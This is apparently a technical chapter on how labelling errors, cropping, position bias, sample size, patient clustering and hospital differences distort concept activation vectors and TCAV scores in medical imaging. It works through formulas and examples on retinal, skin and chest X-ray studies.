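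### Random labelling mistakes shorten the vector

Suppose a share $a$ of the positives lack the concept and a share $b$ of the negatives have it. Suppose also that the mistakes are random, so a mislabelled image looks like any other image of its true kind. If images with the concept average $\mu_1$ and images without it average $\mu_0$, the mean-difference vector is

$$\bigl[(1-a)\mu_1 + a\mu_0\bigr] - \bigl[(1-b)\mu_0 + b\mu_1\bigr] = (1-a-b)(\mu_1 - \mu_0).$$

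When $a + b < 1$, the vector keeps its direction but its length is multiplied by $1-a-b$. It is zero when $a + b = 1$ and reverses direction when $a + b > 1$. The earlier result for random negatives is the case $a = 0$.

Suppose a layer has one unit that responds to microaneurysms and another that responds to specks of dust on the camera lens. Their activations average (3, 1) for retinas with microaneurysms and (1, 1) for retinas without them, so the true direction is (2, 0). If a fraction $a = 0.2$ of the positive examples lack microaneurysms and a fraction $b = 0.1$ of the negative examples have them, the positives average (2.6, 1) and the negatives average (1.2, 1). The difference is (1.4, 0), which is 70% of the original length.

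Shortening the vector doesn't change the sign of any sensitivity, but chance differences make up a larger share of the shorter vector, as they do with random negatives. The analyst would need about twice as many images to estimate its direction equally well.

Mislabelling also lowers the measured accuracy. *Learning from Label Proportions* (2020) derives the relation for sets with different rates of contamination. For ordinary classification errors, averaged equally over the two sets, it is

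$$\text{measured error} = (1-a-b)\times\text{true error} + \frac{a+b}{2}.$$

In the retinal example, a perfect detector would appear 85% accurate, and a detector with a true accuracy of 80% would appear 71% accurate. An analyst could easily blame the network for low accuracy that is partly due to errors in the test labels.

The vector can lose much of its length when a model supplies the labels. In the earlier example of a vision-language model that is 80% accurate on an uncommon sign, 180 of the 260 examples labeled positive lacked the sign, and 20 of the 740 labeled negative had it. Even if the mistakes were random, the vector would keep only 28% of its length.

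Classifier vectors are less robust to mislabelled examples than mean-difference vectors. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) studied the case where every label has the same probability $\rho$ of being flipped. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) describes this as a special case of "mutually contaminated distributions". Flipping only multiplies the mean-difference solution by $1 - 2\rho$, but for standard support vector machines and logistic regression, there are datasets on which any amount of flipping can reduce a perfect classifier to guessing.

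On one such dataset, a support vector machine's average error rose from 0 to 0.15 with 10% of the labels flipped and to 0.42 with 40% flipped, while the mean-based classifier still made no errors. The dataset was built to cause this failure. On ordinary datasets, the mean-based classifier was sometimes worse when few labels were wrong and usually better when many were. Strong regularisation (a large $\lambda$ in the support vector machine's objective) removes the difference between the two classifiers by pushing the support vector machine's solution towards the mean-difference vector.

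### Systematic mistakes turn it

The calculation changes if the mislabelled images have something in common. Let the false positives average $\mu_F$ and the concept images hidden among the negatives average $\mu_M$, while the correctly labelled images still average $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$. Then

$$v = (1-a-b)(\mu_1-\mu_0) + a(\mu_F - \mu_0) - b(\mu_M - \mu_1).$$

The last two terms measure how unusual the mislabelled images are. They are zero when the labelling mistakes are random, but otherwise they can change the vector's direction.

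If the labeller in the retinal example had the same error rates but mistook dust for microaneurysms, the false positives might average (1, 4). The positives would then average (2.6, 1.6), and the vector would be (1.4, 0.6), about 23 degrees from the true direction. A model that ignores microaneurysms and wrongly raises its grade for dusty images could have a gradient of (0, 1). Its true sensitivity to microaneurysms is 0, and the measured sensitivity would also be 0 if the labelling mistakes were random. With these systematic mistakes, the measured sensitivity is 0.6, and the TCAV score is 1 if every image has this gradient.

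Real mistakes in retinal images look more like the second case. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan et al., 2017) compared the majority grade of three ophthalmologists with a consensus that three retina specialists reached by discussing their disagreements. The two differed on 193 images. The most common causes were missed microaneurysms (36%), image artefacts (20%), and disagreement over whether a lesion was a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage (16%).

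These are causes of wrong grades, not error rates for microaneurysm labels, but each would affect a vector differently:

- Artefacts often come from dust or a lens fault that recurs across many images, so false positives of this kind would add a camera's marks to the vector.
- Haemorrhages among the positives would add the haemorrhage direction.
- The microaneurysms that graders miss are probably the faintest. Leaving them out of the positives would give a vector for conspicuous microaneurysms, which is a milder problem.

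Shrinking an image can remove the feature it was labelled for. People label the full-size photograph, but the network receives the reduced one. According to Krause and colleagues, a microaneurysm may fill one pixel or less of a retinal photograph that measures 299 by 299 pixels, and about 6.8 pixels at 779 by 779. If shrinking removes the microaneurysms, the vector reflects only the other differences between the sets. Very high resolution may not be necessary, though, as their classifier improved little above about 450 by 450.

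### Whole images, crops and masks

Cropping an image to the concept removes other findings, but it also removes things that belong to the concept. Streaks, for example, extend from the edge of a mole, and a tight crop may not show that edge. Enlarging the crop to fill the network's input also changes the scale. Enlarging a crop from 100 to 779 pixels wide multiplies every area by about 61, so a microaneurysm that covered 6.8 pixels would cover about 410. The network has learned to grade retinas in which microaneurysms are dots, so its response to a large red disc may have little to do with microaneurysms.

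A mask blanks out everything except the outlined region, which keeps the concept's scale and position. However, it also adds an artificial border whose shape can reveal the label. If every positive has a streak-shaped window and every negative a round one, a vector can separate them without using anything inside the windows. *ConEx* takes both its positives and its negatives from masked regions, so the presence of a mask doesn't distinguish the sets, but the mask shapes still might. Applying each positive's mask to a negative image as well would remove that difference.

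Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tried a third option, leaving the images whole and using the outlines only when fitting the vector. Their method maps the vector's total evidence for the concept at each location in the layer and trains the vector so that the map matches the outline. They compared it with ordinary vectors on images of everyday objects, then replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random ones to see how much accuracy depended on the surroundings. They also tried "pooled" versions, which give each channel (the output of one learned filter) the same weight everywhere in the image.

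| Vector | Accuracy, original backgrounds | Accuracy, random backgrounds | Share of positive evidence inside the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.161 |
| Mean-difference | 0.804 | 0.535 | 0.143 |
| Fitted to outlines | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.231 |
| Classifier, pooled | 0.848 | 0.571 | 0.186 |
| Mean-difference, pooled | 0.823 | 0.539 | 0.155 |
| Fitted to outlines, pooled | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.225 |

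Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5, so the ordinary vectors lost most of their ability to detect the objects once the usual backgrounds were removed. Part of the loss may be because the edited pictures look unnatural, but that applies to every row, and the vectors fitted to outlines lost far less. However, a purer vector can capture less of the concept. The vectors fitted to outlines were still poor detectors and tended to pick up textures, such as shiny metal for "car", whereas the classifier vectors responded to wheels as well as to roads.

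The mean-difference vectors did worst on random backgrounds, and more training images didn't make them more accurate. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues attribute this to averaging. If 99 of 100 positives share an irrelevant feature, the one exception barely changes the mean, while a classifier can use exceptions to learn that the feature is unreliable. Mean-difference vectors otherwise suit sensitivity testing, but this drawback makes pure examples more important for them than for classifier vectors.

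For small, separate lesions, masks of matching shape seem the best of these options if someone has drawn the outlines. Whole images with the other findings balanced are safer for a sign that depends on its surroundings.

### Pasting lesions onto healthy retinas

Editing offers more control than cropping, because the experimenter can add one finding to an otherwise healthy image. Corbetta, Six Dijkstra and colleagues did this for microaneurysms in *In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* (2025), using the FGADR collection, in which experts outlined the lesions pixel by pixel.

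They first flipped all the left-eye photographs so that every eye looked like a right eye. For backgrounds, they took images with no outlined lesions and discarded any that looked irregular. They then made each pair of examples as follows:

1. For the positive, they cut the outlined lesions from a diseased retina and pasted them onto a healthy background.
2. For the negative, they cut patches from the same locations in a different healthy retina and pasted those onto a healthy background.
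3. They repeated the pasting with further source images, up to a chosen number per example.

Pasting healthy patches into the negatives is the best feature of the design. If the negatives were unedited photographs, signs of editing alone would distinguish the positives from the negatives. The number of source images is a compromise, since more pasting strengthens the concept but makes the image look less natural. The researchers made 128 pairs.

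To check whether a network could tell the sets apart, the researchers fitted classifier vectors with 128 images at each layer of a ResNet50 and tested them on 64 others made from different source images. The network had been trained to detect diabetic retinopathy on a separate dataset, APTOS. Accuracy was close to chance with one source image per example, much higher with five, and higher still with ten, the most they tried. A network trained on FGADR itself gave similar accuracies, which they take to suggest that the concept examples are robust to a change of dataset.

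The poor result with one source image is understandable because a microaneurysm covers very few pixels. It also shows that 128 pairs can be too few when the concept is only faintly present in each pair.

Good separation with ten source images doesn't prove that the vector represents microaneurysms, and Corbetta and colleagues themselves call separability necessary but not sufficient. The two kinds of patch differ in more than the lesion. One comes from a diseased eye and the other from a healthy eye, so they may differ in colour, sharpness or camera. If $L$ is the effect of the lesions, $D$ the effect of everything else that comes with patches from diseased eyes, and $H$ the effect of patches from healthy eyes, the mean-difference vector is

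$$v = L + (D - H).$$

The design makes $D$ and $H$ more alike but does not guarantee that they cancel. A patch from a healthy retina probably blends into another healthy retina better than a patch from a diseased retina does, so the seams around the patches in the negatives would be fainter.

None of the reported results rules this out. Each extra source image adds both lesions and seams, so either could explain the rise in accuracy. The test images came from different sources but went through the same editing, and any network that detects edges could respond to a seam, whether it was trained on APTOS or FGADR. A useful control would paste in lesion-free patches from diseased eyes. If the resulting images scored as positives, $D - H$ would be a large part of the vector.

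The researchers mainly wanted to use such vectors to guide training. They added a penalty that pushes a network's activations towards the directions of the concept vectors, trained the network to separate healthy from diseased eyes on APTOS, and tested it on five other collections. The figures are balanced accuracies in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Training guided by concept vectors |
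|---|---|---|
| RLDR | 52.06 | 51.75 |
| IDRiD | 68.67 | 69.48 |
| DeepDR | 55.83 | 58.33 |
| DDR | 57.17 | 59.70 |
| EyePACS | 52.10 | 52.31 |
| Average of the five | 57.17 | 58.31 |
| APTOS | 96.8 | 94.7 |

The average gain of 1.14 points is reported as statistically significant, but it is small, and the score on APTOS fell by 2.1 points. Both networks remained close to chance (50%) on several collections. Adding the guidance to a different concept-based model raised its average from 59.78 to 61.18.

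The benefit was larger when the researchers put artificial markers on the training images that revealed the diagnosis, then swapped the markers in the test images. Guidance raised balanced accuracy from 43.7% to 65.7% for one network, DenseNet121, and from 18.0% to 49.1% for InceptionV3. For the largest, ResNet152, it rose only from 14.6% to 16.8%. The researchers note that the results for individual networks weren't statistically significant. Guidance also lowered some networks' accuracy on images without markers. InceptionV3's fell from 79.7% to 66.3%.

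These results suggest that the vectors contain useful information, but the results are only indirect evidence of purity. Such a penalty restricts what a network can learn, which might make it rely less on markers even if the vectors were partly wrong. Guiding training with vectors for an irrelevant concept would show how much of the benefit depends on microaneurysms.

### Position as an impurity

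The output of a convolutional layer is a grid of locations with many channels at each one. The usual procedure flattens this grid into one long list, so a concept activation vector can have a large weight for a channel on the left of the image and none for the same channel on the right. If the positive examples always show the concept on one side, the vector encodes that location along with the concept.

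Nicolson and colleagues demonstrated this with Elements, their synthetic images of coloured shapes. They made positive sets in which a concept such as "striped" could appear anywhere, only on the left or only on the right. They then put each vector's numbers back into the grid and computed the size of the weights at each location:

$$S(h,w) = \sqrt{\sum_{d} v_{h,w,d}^2}\,,$$

where $h$ and $w$ give the location and $d$ runs over the channels. When the concept could appear anywhere, the map was even on average. When it appeared on one side, the weights were concentrated there and close to zero elsewhere. The average can hide a good deal, because single vectors for stripes in everyday photographs had patchy maps that differed with each draw of negatives and evened out only over many draws.

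Position also changed the scores. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the TCAV scores were high for stripes in general and for stripes on the left, but often no different from chance for stripes on the right. An analyst whose striped examples were all on the right could conclude that the network doesn't use stripes for this class. Position was part of this class's definition, so a difference between the two sides was to be expected. But Nicolson and colleagues also found a few cases in everyday photographs where the score fell on one side of chance when the examples showed only the middle of the concept images, and on the other side when they showed only the edges.

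In their melanoma study, some skin images have dark borders, which are black rectangles along the edge. The vectors for dark borders had their largest weights at the top, suggesting that most of the example images had the border there. The researchers refitted the vectors for dark borders, dark corners and rulers after randomly flipping the example images horizontally, vertically or both.

Accuracy rose for all three artefacts, and more TCAV scores became significant. The researchers conclude that the original examples were biased towards one position. But to their surprise, the maps for dark borders barely changed, and they suggest that the network itself represents borders unevenly. Accuracy may also have risen because flipping gave the classifier more varied images to learn from. Flipping only left to right would help to separate the two explanations, since it adds variety but leaves a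 border at the top where it was.

The new scores were still hard to interpret, so removing an impurity from the examples doesn't guarantee a clear answer about the model. For rulers, one layer's score was above chance and another's was below it, although the accuracies of the two layers' vectors differed by less than one percentage point.

Pooling, as in the table of everyday objects above, removes position from the vector directly. The vector has one weight $\alpha_d$ per channel, so its response to an activation $z$ is

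$$v \cdot z = \sum_d \alpha_d \sum_{h,w} z_{h,w,d}\,,$$

and moving the same activation to another location changes nothing. It improved accuracy on random backgrounds for all three kinds of vector, though only slightly for the mean difference. It isn't a complete cure, because a network can encode position in the channels themselves. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that vectors for "building" often responded to the upper corners of the image, perhaps as a clue to the sky. Pooling made this much less common but didn't eliminate it.

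Whether position is an impurity depends on the concept. Dark corners are in the corners by definition, and a vector for them should reflect that. Krause and colleagues counted hard exudates, which are fatty deposits in the retina, as a sign of macular oedema needing referral only if they lay within one disc diameter of the macula, the area responsible for central vision. Flipping the photographs preserves that distance, so it can safely balance left and right for this concept, while pooling would discard the positional information that makes the exudates grounds for referral.

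## How many examples are needed

Even if the positives and negatives differ only in the intended concept, another sample of the same kinds of images would give a somewhat different vector. The size of the difference depends on the number of positives, negatives and repeated fits. These numbers aren't interchangeable. In the melanoma study by Nicolson and colleagues, for example, all 30 runs for a concept used the same 70 positives, so repeating the fit added no new positives.

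Repeating the fit many times can help less than it seems to. In *Translating theory into practice*, Lucieri and colleagues fitted 100 vectors per concept and averaged them into one. For each fit, they randomly discarded images from the larger of the positive and negative sets until the two were the same size. For a rare sign, the negative set is larger, so all 100 vectors share the same positives.

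### Perfect separation from a few dozen images

As noted earlier, a classifier can separate a small set of training images perfectly even if the network doesn't represent the concept. It is enough to find weights $w$ and an offset $b$ with

$$w \cdot a_i + b = t_i \quad \text{for every image } i,$$

where $t_i$ is the image's label, +1 or −1. With 60 positives, 60 negatives and the 100,352 numbers per image of ResNet50's last convolutional layer, this is 120 equations with 100,353 unknowns. Unless some activations are exact combinations of others, a solution exists whatever the labels are. An analyst can check this by shuffling the labels, since a classifier with a weak enough penalty will separate the shuffled sets perfectly too. The guarantee ends only when the number of images passes 100,353. Averaging the layer over its grid of locations leaves 2,048 numbers per image, which is still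 far more than 120. Training accuracy therefore can't show whether there are enough examples either.

Each image also matters more when there are so many dimensions. The images nearest a support vector machine's boundary determine its position, and Schmalwasser and colleagues found that in modern networks, these images make up a large share of the examples. Almost any unusual image in a small set can therefore affect the concept vector's direction.

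### The separate effects of positives and negatives

For the mean-difference vector, the effect of sample size has an exact formula. Let the activations of single images have covariance $\Sigma_P$ in the concept population and $\Sigma_N$ in the comparison population. If the analyst draws $n_P$ positives and $n_N$ negatives independently, Schnoor and colleagues show that the vector's covariance is

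$$\operatorname{Cov}(v_{\text{mean}}) = \frac{\Sigma_P}{n_P} + \frac{\Sigma_N}{n_N}.$$

The average of $n$ independent images has $1/n$ of the variance of one image, and subtracting one independent average from another adds their variances.

If positive and negative images each have a variance of 1, a vector computed from 50 of each has a variance of 1/50 + 1/50 = 0.04. Raising the number of negatives to 5,000 only reduces this by about half, to 1/50 + 1/5,000 = 0.0202. With 50 positives, no number of negatives can reduce it below 0.02.

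If a layer has 1,000 independent units, each with variance 1, the expected squared length of the error is 1,000 times the variance in the table. If the concept moves the average activation by a distance of 8, comparing that squared length with $8^2$ gives the angle between the estimated and true directions.

| Positives | Negatives | Variance per unit | Typical angle from the true direction |
|---|---|---|---|
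| 50 | 50 | 0.04 | 38° |
| 25 | 5,000 | 0.0402 | 38° |
| 50 | 5,000 | 0.0202 | 29° |
| 100 | 100 | 0.02 | 29° |
| 500 | 500 | 0.004 | 14° |

An analyst with 50 positive and 50 negative examples benefits slightly more from adding 50 of each than from adding 4,950 negatives. A similar gain therefore takes far fewer new examples if experts can label more positives than if the collection has run out of them.

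Held-out accuracy wouldn't show the difference between these rows, because the concept is so easy to detect in this layer that even a vector 38 degrees from the true direction classifies more than 99.9% of new images correctly. Accuracy can therefore level off while more examples would still change the direction considerably.

### Adding random negatives

Wenkmann and Garreau studied what happens when the analyst keeps the same positives and adds more and more random negatives. For logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, they make four assumptions:

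- The random activations surround the mean of the positives, so that in every direction a reasonable share of them lies beyond it.
- As the negatives outnumber the positives, the classifier's offset falls at a predictable rate.
- The vector $\beta_N$ from $N$ random images approaches a fixed limit $\beta_\infty$.
- Extreme activations are rare.

They take it as given that the vector approaches a limit and prove how quickly it does so:

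$$\sqrt{N}\,(\beta_N - \beta_\infty) \to \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma).$$

When the number of random images $N$ is large, the vector's random error is roughly normal, and its variance shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. The error in any one image's concept sensitivity behaves the same way, because the sensitivity is the vector's dot product with a fixed gradient.

The first assumption may not hold in medical work. If every positive image had a mask and no random image did, all the random activations might lie on one side of the positives, and the theorem wouldn't apply. Wenkmann and Garreau consider the assumption mild, and it probably is when both sets are ordinary photographs.

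Wenkmann and Garreau tested the $1/N$ rule on image, text, tabular and image-text models. For a ResNet50 with the concepts "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted", they fitted 50 vectors at each of several values of $N$ from 10 to 300 and repeated the experiment ten times. According to the curves they fitted for one layer, the variance fell by about 95% for mean-difference vectors and 86% for logistic regression, but by only 37% for support vector machines, the default in the original software. They also derived a $1/N$ rule for support vector machines, so 300 images may be too few for it to show clearly. An analyst who uses the default classifier shouldn't count on extra negatives to stabilise the vector.

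### Why the score can remain unstable

The TCAV score doesn't stabilize as reliably as the vector as more random examples are added. In the same ResNet50 layer, with logistic regression, the score's standard deviation on the fitted curve falls from about 0.07 with 10 random images to 0.04 with 300, where it levels off. In one layer of a text classifier, it levels off at about 0.15.

Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to borderline images, whose concept sensitivity is at or near zero. If an image's true sensitivity is exactly zero, its estimated sign is equally likely to be positive or negative, however many random images the analyst uses as negative examples. If the true sensitivity is a tenth of the noise that a single random image contributes, the estimated sign is correct about 62% of the time with 10 random images, 84% with 100 and 99.9% with 1,000.

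Borderline images don't flip independently, because every image in the class is scored with the same vector. If a fifth of the images are borderline and have similar gradients, a new draw of negative examples could move the score from 0.5 to 0.7.

For a stable vector, perhaps to remove a bias from a model, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend using the mean difference and as many random images as possible. For a stable score, they recommend dividing the random images among several runs and averaging the scores. The variance of the average over $s$ independent runs falls in proportion to $1/s$, so adding runs continues to reduce it after increasing $N$ stops helping.

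### What the runs leave out

This theory treats the positives as fixed, so the limit $\beta_\infty$ is specific to one set of positives. Another 50 images of the same sign would have a different limit. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor and colleagues treat both the positives and the negatives as random. They show that even with unlimited negatives, the covariance of the mean-difference vector can't fall below $\Sigma_P/n_P$. When positives are scarce, most of the variation comes from the choice of positives.

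When every run uses the same positives, the spread between runs can greatly understate the uncertainty. With 30 positives and 500 runs, each using 30 new negatives, averaging the sensitivities of mean-difference vectors over all the runs is the same as using 15,000 negatives once. If the two populations have equal variance, the negatives contribute 1/15,000 of that variance to the average and the positives contribute 1/30, which is 500 times as much. An error bar based on the spread between runs reflects only the negatives' contribution, so it would be about 22 times too short for judging what another 30 positives would give.

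The analyst can avoid this by redrawing the positives in each run. *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection* did this for its 20 pairs of image sets. If there are only 50 positives in total, drawing 50 from them with replacement each time gives a rough estimate of the variance that is missed when every run uses the same positives.

Wenkmann and Garreau varied the number of positive examples in an appendix. They kept the procedure for random images fixed, drew concept sets of different sizes from one pool and refitted the vector for each set. Larger sets gave more stable vectors and sensitivities for image, tabular, text and image-text models, but the scores improved less smoothly. They caution that a larger set can still represent the concept poorly.

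Drawing from one pool may also make the improvement look larger than it is. If a pool has 50 images and each draw takes 40 without repeats, any two draws share at least 30 images, and the variance between draws would be a fifth of the variance between separate sets of 40. None of these experiments used medical images.

### One vector or several?

Schnoor and colleagues disagree with the advice to split the images between runs. Using fewer images in each run makes its vector noisier, which pulls the average score towards 0.5. They recommend fitting one vector to all the examples and replacing the count of signs with the smooth score described earlier.

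The steepness of that score should depend on how precisely the examples determine each image's sensitivity. If $g$ is the gradient at an image, the sensitivity along the mean-difference vector has variance

$$\tau^2 = \frac{g^\top \Sigma_P\, g}{n_P} + \frac{g^\top \Sigma_N\, g}{n_N}.$$

The analyst divides the sensitivity by its standard error $\tau$ and applies the standard normal cumulative distribution function $\Phi$ to get a score. When the variances are estimated from the examples, the ratio is Welch's t-statistic for the difference between positives and negatives along the gradient. A sensitivity one standard error above zero scores 0.84, and one a tenth of a standard error above zero scores 0.54. Because $\tau$ includes the sampling error of the positives, a small positive set moves the score towards 0.5 unless the effect is strong.

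If the analyst has no prior expectation about the effect, $\Phi(S/\tau)$ is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. A flatter version, $\Phi\bigl(S/(\tau\sqrt{s-1})\bigr)$, has the same average as the score from $s$ separate runs and never has a larger variance. The table gives the model's results for 400 examples, for an image with no true sensitivity and for one whose true sensitivity is a tenth of the noise from a single example. Standard deviations are in brackets.

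| Method | No true sensitivity | Weak positive sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| One vector, sign only | 0.50 (0.50) | 0.98 (0.15) |
| Average sign from five vectors, 80 examples each | 0.50 (0.22) | 0.81 (0.17) |
| One vector, smooth score matched to five runs | 0.50 (0.18) | 0.81 (0.12) |
| One vector, smooth score as a probability | 0.50 (0.29) | 0.92 (0.13) |

Splitting the examples makes the score much steadier for the image with no sensitivity. For the weakly sensitive image, it moves the average further from 1 and increases the spread. The matched smooth score has the same averages with less variation, and the analyst fits only one vector.

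The two recommendations conflict less when random negatives are plentiful. Each run can then use all the positives and a full set of negatives, so averaging only adds computing time. Dividing scarce positives between runs is much worse, since splitting 50 positives over five runs leaves ten for each vector.

Schnoor and colleagues tested the scores on photographs of birds, with ten attributes, ten species and 40, 160 or 400 examples. The matched smooth score varied least, and the ranking of the attributes hardly changed. When they compared the scores with a reference vector that gave each species equal weight, the error for some smooth scores rose slightly with more examples. Some attributes are more common in certain species, so the ordinary vectors partly represented species, and larger samples estimated this mixture more precisely. The same could happen when a clinical sign overlaps with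 a diagnosis.

### Where the figure of 50 comes from

Medical studies usually use one fixed number of positives, but Daneshjou and colleagues tested how held-out accuracy changed with the number of images per concept. They did this before using SkinCon to explain a skin cancer classifier's mistakes. For each concept, they trained a linear support vector machine on equal numbers of positives and negatives, tested it on ten other images, and repeated this 25 times. Accuracy averaged over the concepts levelled off at around 50 images, so they used 50 as the minimum for their later experiments.

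This is useful evidence that a few dozen images can be enough to detect skin findings about as well as a somewhat larger set. But the average at each size covers only the concepts with enough images, so the concepts change with the sample size. Based on the dataset's image counts, with five positives set aside for testing, 37 concepts have enough images for 10 training positives, 22 for 50 and 16 for 100. The common concepts that remain may be easier or harder to detect than the rare ones that drop out, and either would change the shape of the curve. Following the same 16 concepts from 10 images to 100 would remove this problem.

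The test also measured accuracy, not the stability of the vectors. *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*, a chest X-ray study, shows how much the two can differ. It used 250 positive and 250 negative examples per vector, five times the SkinCon minimum, in the internal layer of a network trained to reconstruct X-rays. For atelectasis, vectors from different batches of the same image collection had an average cosine similarity of only 0.27 in one collection and 0.22 in another. The spread of the individual values suggests that these averages include each vector's similarity with itself, which is always 1. If each average covered ten vectors, which would be consistent with the reported spreads, the average similarity between different batches was only about 0.18 and 0.13.

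A similarity of this kind can give a rough idea of how many images would be enough. For mean-difference vectors from separate samples, if the similarity is $c$ at the current sample size, then with $K$ times as many images it should be about

$$c_K = \frac{Kc}{1 + (K-1)c}.$$

Using ten times as many images would raise agreement from 0.18 to about 0.69. This is only a guide because the X-ray study used classifier vectors, but it suggests that 2,500 positives would still leave noticeable disagreement. An analyst with 50 positives can do a similar check by fitting one vector to each half of the set and applying the formula with $K = 2$.

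Averaging several vectors raised the reported similarity in the X-ray study to 0.97. By the same formula, a similarity that high would take roughly 150 separate batches in each average, or more than 35,000 X-rays with atelectasis. The first collection has only 32,717 patients, so the averages probably reused many images. If so, 0.97 overstates how closely vectors from different patients would agree.

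Outside medicine, *Example-Based Concept Analysis Framework for Deep Weather Forecast Models* (2025) compares 10, 20 and 50 examples per concept. The average importance scores were 0.098, 0.084 and 0.115, with no clear trend. The researchers used a minimum of 20 because it kept 63 concepts, compared with 43 at a minimum of 50. That is a reasonable compromise for exploring a model, but similar scores don't show that the vectors were equally good.

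Researchers studying rare medical signs often have to work with few examples. Lucieri and colleagues list the small number of concept images among the reasons they couldn't analyse every skin finding thoroughly. The experiment with pasted retinal images doesn't show how many examples are needed either, because it added source images to each example and kept the number of examples the same. Medical researchers could borrow the design of *Knowledge graphs for empirical concept retrieval* (2024), which used 30, 50, 200 and 1,000 images per concept and ten draws of negative examples.

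Fifty positive examples is a sensible minimum for a first attempt, but there is no good evidence that this is enough to produce a stable concept activation vector.

### Effective sample size

All of these formulas assume independent images, but medical images often aren't, because several come from the same patient, slide or visit. Two patches from the same slide share a stain, a scanner and a tumour, so the second adds less information than a patch from someone else would.

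The effective sample size is the number of independent images that would carry as much information. If $n$ images come in groups of $m$, and two images from the same group have correlation $r$, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,r}.$$

If 100 patches come from ten slides, ten from each, and patches from the same slide have a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 100 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 18. The covariance formula then divides the positives' variance by 18 instead of 100. The effective sample size would be 100 if patches from the same slide were uncorrelated, and 10, the number of slides, if they were identical.

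Taking more patches from the same slides hardly helps. A thousand patches from these ten slides would have an effective sample size of only 19.8, and no number of patches could raise it above 20. Spreading the original 100 patches over 50 slides, with two from each, would raise it to 67. A fixed annotation budget is usually better spent on marking a few regions on many slides. Even so, a study that samples at least 100 patches per concept from 45 slides, as Gamble and colleagues did, may find a rare feature on only a few of them.

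Uneven groups lower the effective size further. Suppose one slide supplies 55 of the 100 patches and nine others supply five each. In the formula, $m$ becomes the sum of the squared group sizes divided by $n$, which is 32.5, and the effective size falls to 6. If the analyst instead averages the activations within each slide and then averages the ten results, every slide gets equal weight and the effective size rises to about 17.

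The correlation is the share of the variance that lies between slides rather than within them, and it depends on the direction in the layer. It will be high for units that respond to stain and lower for units that respond to the shape of single cells. For a concept sensitivity, the relevant correlation is the one along the model's gradient. An analyst can estimate it by taking the dot product of each activation with the gradient and comparing how much the results vary between and within slides.

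Chest X-ray collections contain multiple images of the same patient, which add less information than images of different patients. CheXpert, for example, has 224,316 X-rays from 65,240 people. A small random sample will include few repeats, but a sample of one uncommon finding may include many, since patients in intensive care are often X-rayed repeatedly. Flipped or cropped copies of an image add even less than repeat X-rays, because they show the same patient at the same moment.

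### Splitting by patient

Repeated patients can also make held-out accuracy misleading. Suppose ten slides show a concept and ten others don't, and each slide has a slightly different stain. In a layer with thousands of dimensions, a classifier can learn to recognise the 20 stains. Even if the network doesn't represent the concept, the classifier will be right nearly every time on other patches from the same slides, but only about half the time on slides from new patients.

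The analyst should divide the patients into training and test groups before choosing any images, so that every image from one patient, positive or negative, stays in the same group. Dividing by slide isn't enough if a patient has several slides. With only a few patients, the analyst can hold out each in turn and average the results. Daneshjou and colleagues held out images rather than patients in their test, so the accuracies could be too high if the atlases contain several photographs of one patient.

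In repeated runs, redrawing patches from the same ten slides shows how much the vector depends on the choice of patches, while redrawing the patients shows how much it would change with different patients. Reporting the number of patients alongside the number of images lets readers judge which kind of variation a study's error bars describe.

Patients who supply both positive and negative examples are especially valuable. If the 100 positive patches and 100 negative patches come from different slides, ten per slide, the variance of the mean difference is 2/18, or about 0.11. If each of ten slides supplies ten of each, anything the slide adds to both cancels when the means are subtracted, and the variance falls to 0.01. This pairing doesn't help with differences in the concept itself. If lobular carcinoma looks different in each patient, ten patients still provide only ten versions of it.

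## Concept examples from a different distribution

Three sets of images affect a concept sensitivity: the images that trained the model, the concept examples and the images being explained. Each can come from a different hospital, camera or group of patients. The formula for concept sensitivity shows where each set matters:

$$S_k(x) = \nabla h_k(f(x)) \cdot v .$$

The training images determine the network, and therefore both $f$ and $h_k$. The concept examples determine the vector $v$ within that network. The images being explained supply $x$, the point where the analyst measures the gradient. Scores that stay the same when one set changes could still change a great deal when another does.

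*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) changed the concept examples and kept the network fixed. *Generalizability of Concept Knowledge in Machine Learning Using TCAV Scores* (Schwinghammer, Schmalwasser and colleagues, 2025) kept the same concept examples and changed the other two sets. Two medical studies from earlier sections, one on skin lesions and one on chest X-rays, also changed the concept examples.

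| Study | Training images | Concept examples | Images explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | Same | ADE20k or Pascal (everyday photographs) | None, because they compared the vectors directly |
| *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors* | Same | NIH or CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Same |
| Lucieri and colleagues | Same | derm7pt or PH² (skin lesions) | Same |
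| Schwinghammer and colleagues | BCN20000, HAM10000 or MSK (skin lesions) | Same | BCN20000, HAM10000 or MSK |

### Positives from one hospital and negatives from another

Images vary by hospital. For tissue slides, *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) lists differences in staining, scanners, surgical techniques and laboratory protocols. In the worst case, all the positives come from one hospital and all the negatives from another. By the overlap formula, the mean-difference vector is then $A + H$, where $A$ is the effect of the concept and $H$ is the whole difference between the hospitals.

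Suppose the examples of fluid around the lungs come from one hospital and the comparison images come from another. One unit in a layer responds to fluid, and another responds to image sharpness. Fluid raises the first unit by 1, and the first hospital's scanner raises the second unit by 3 compared with the other hospital's. The vector labelled "fluid" is then (1, 3), about 72 degrees from the true direction, (1, 0). If the model's gradient is (0.5, −0.4), the true sensitivity to fluid is 0.5, but the measured sensitivity is 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7.

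Held-out accuracy would be high if the held-out images came from the same two hospitals, because sharpness easily separates the two hospitals' images. Splitting the images by patient wouldn't reveal the problem either.

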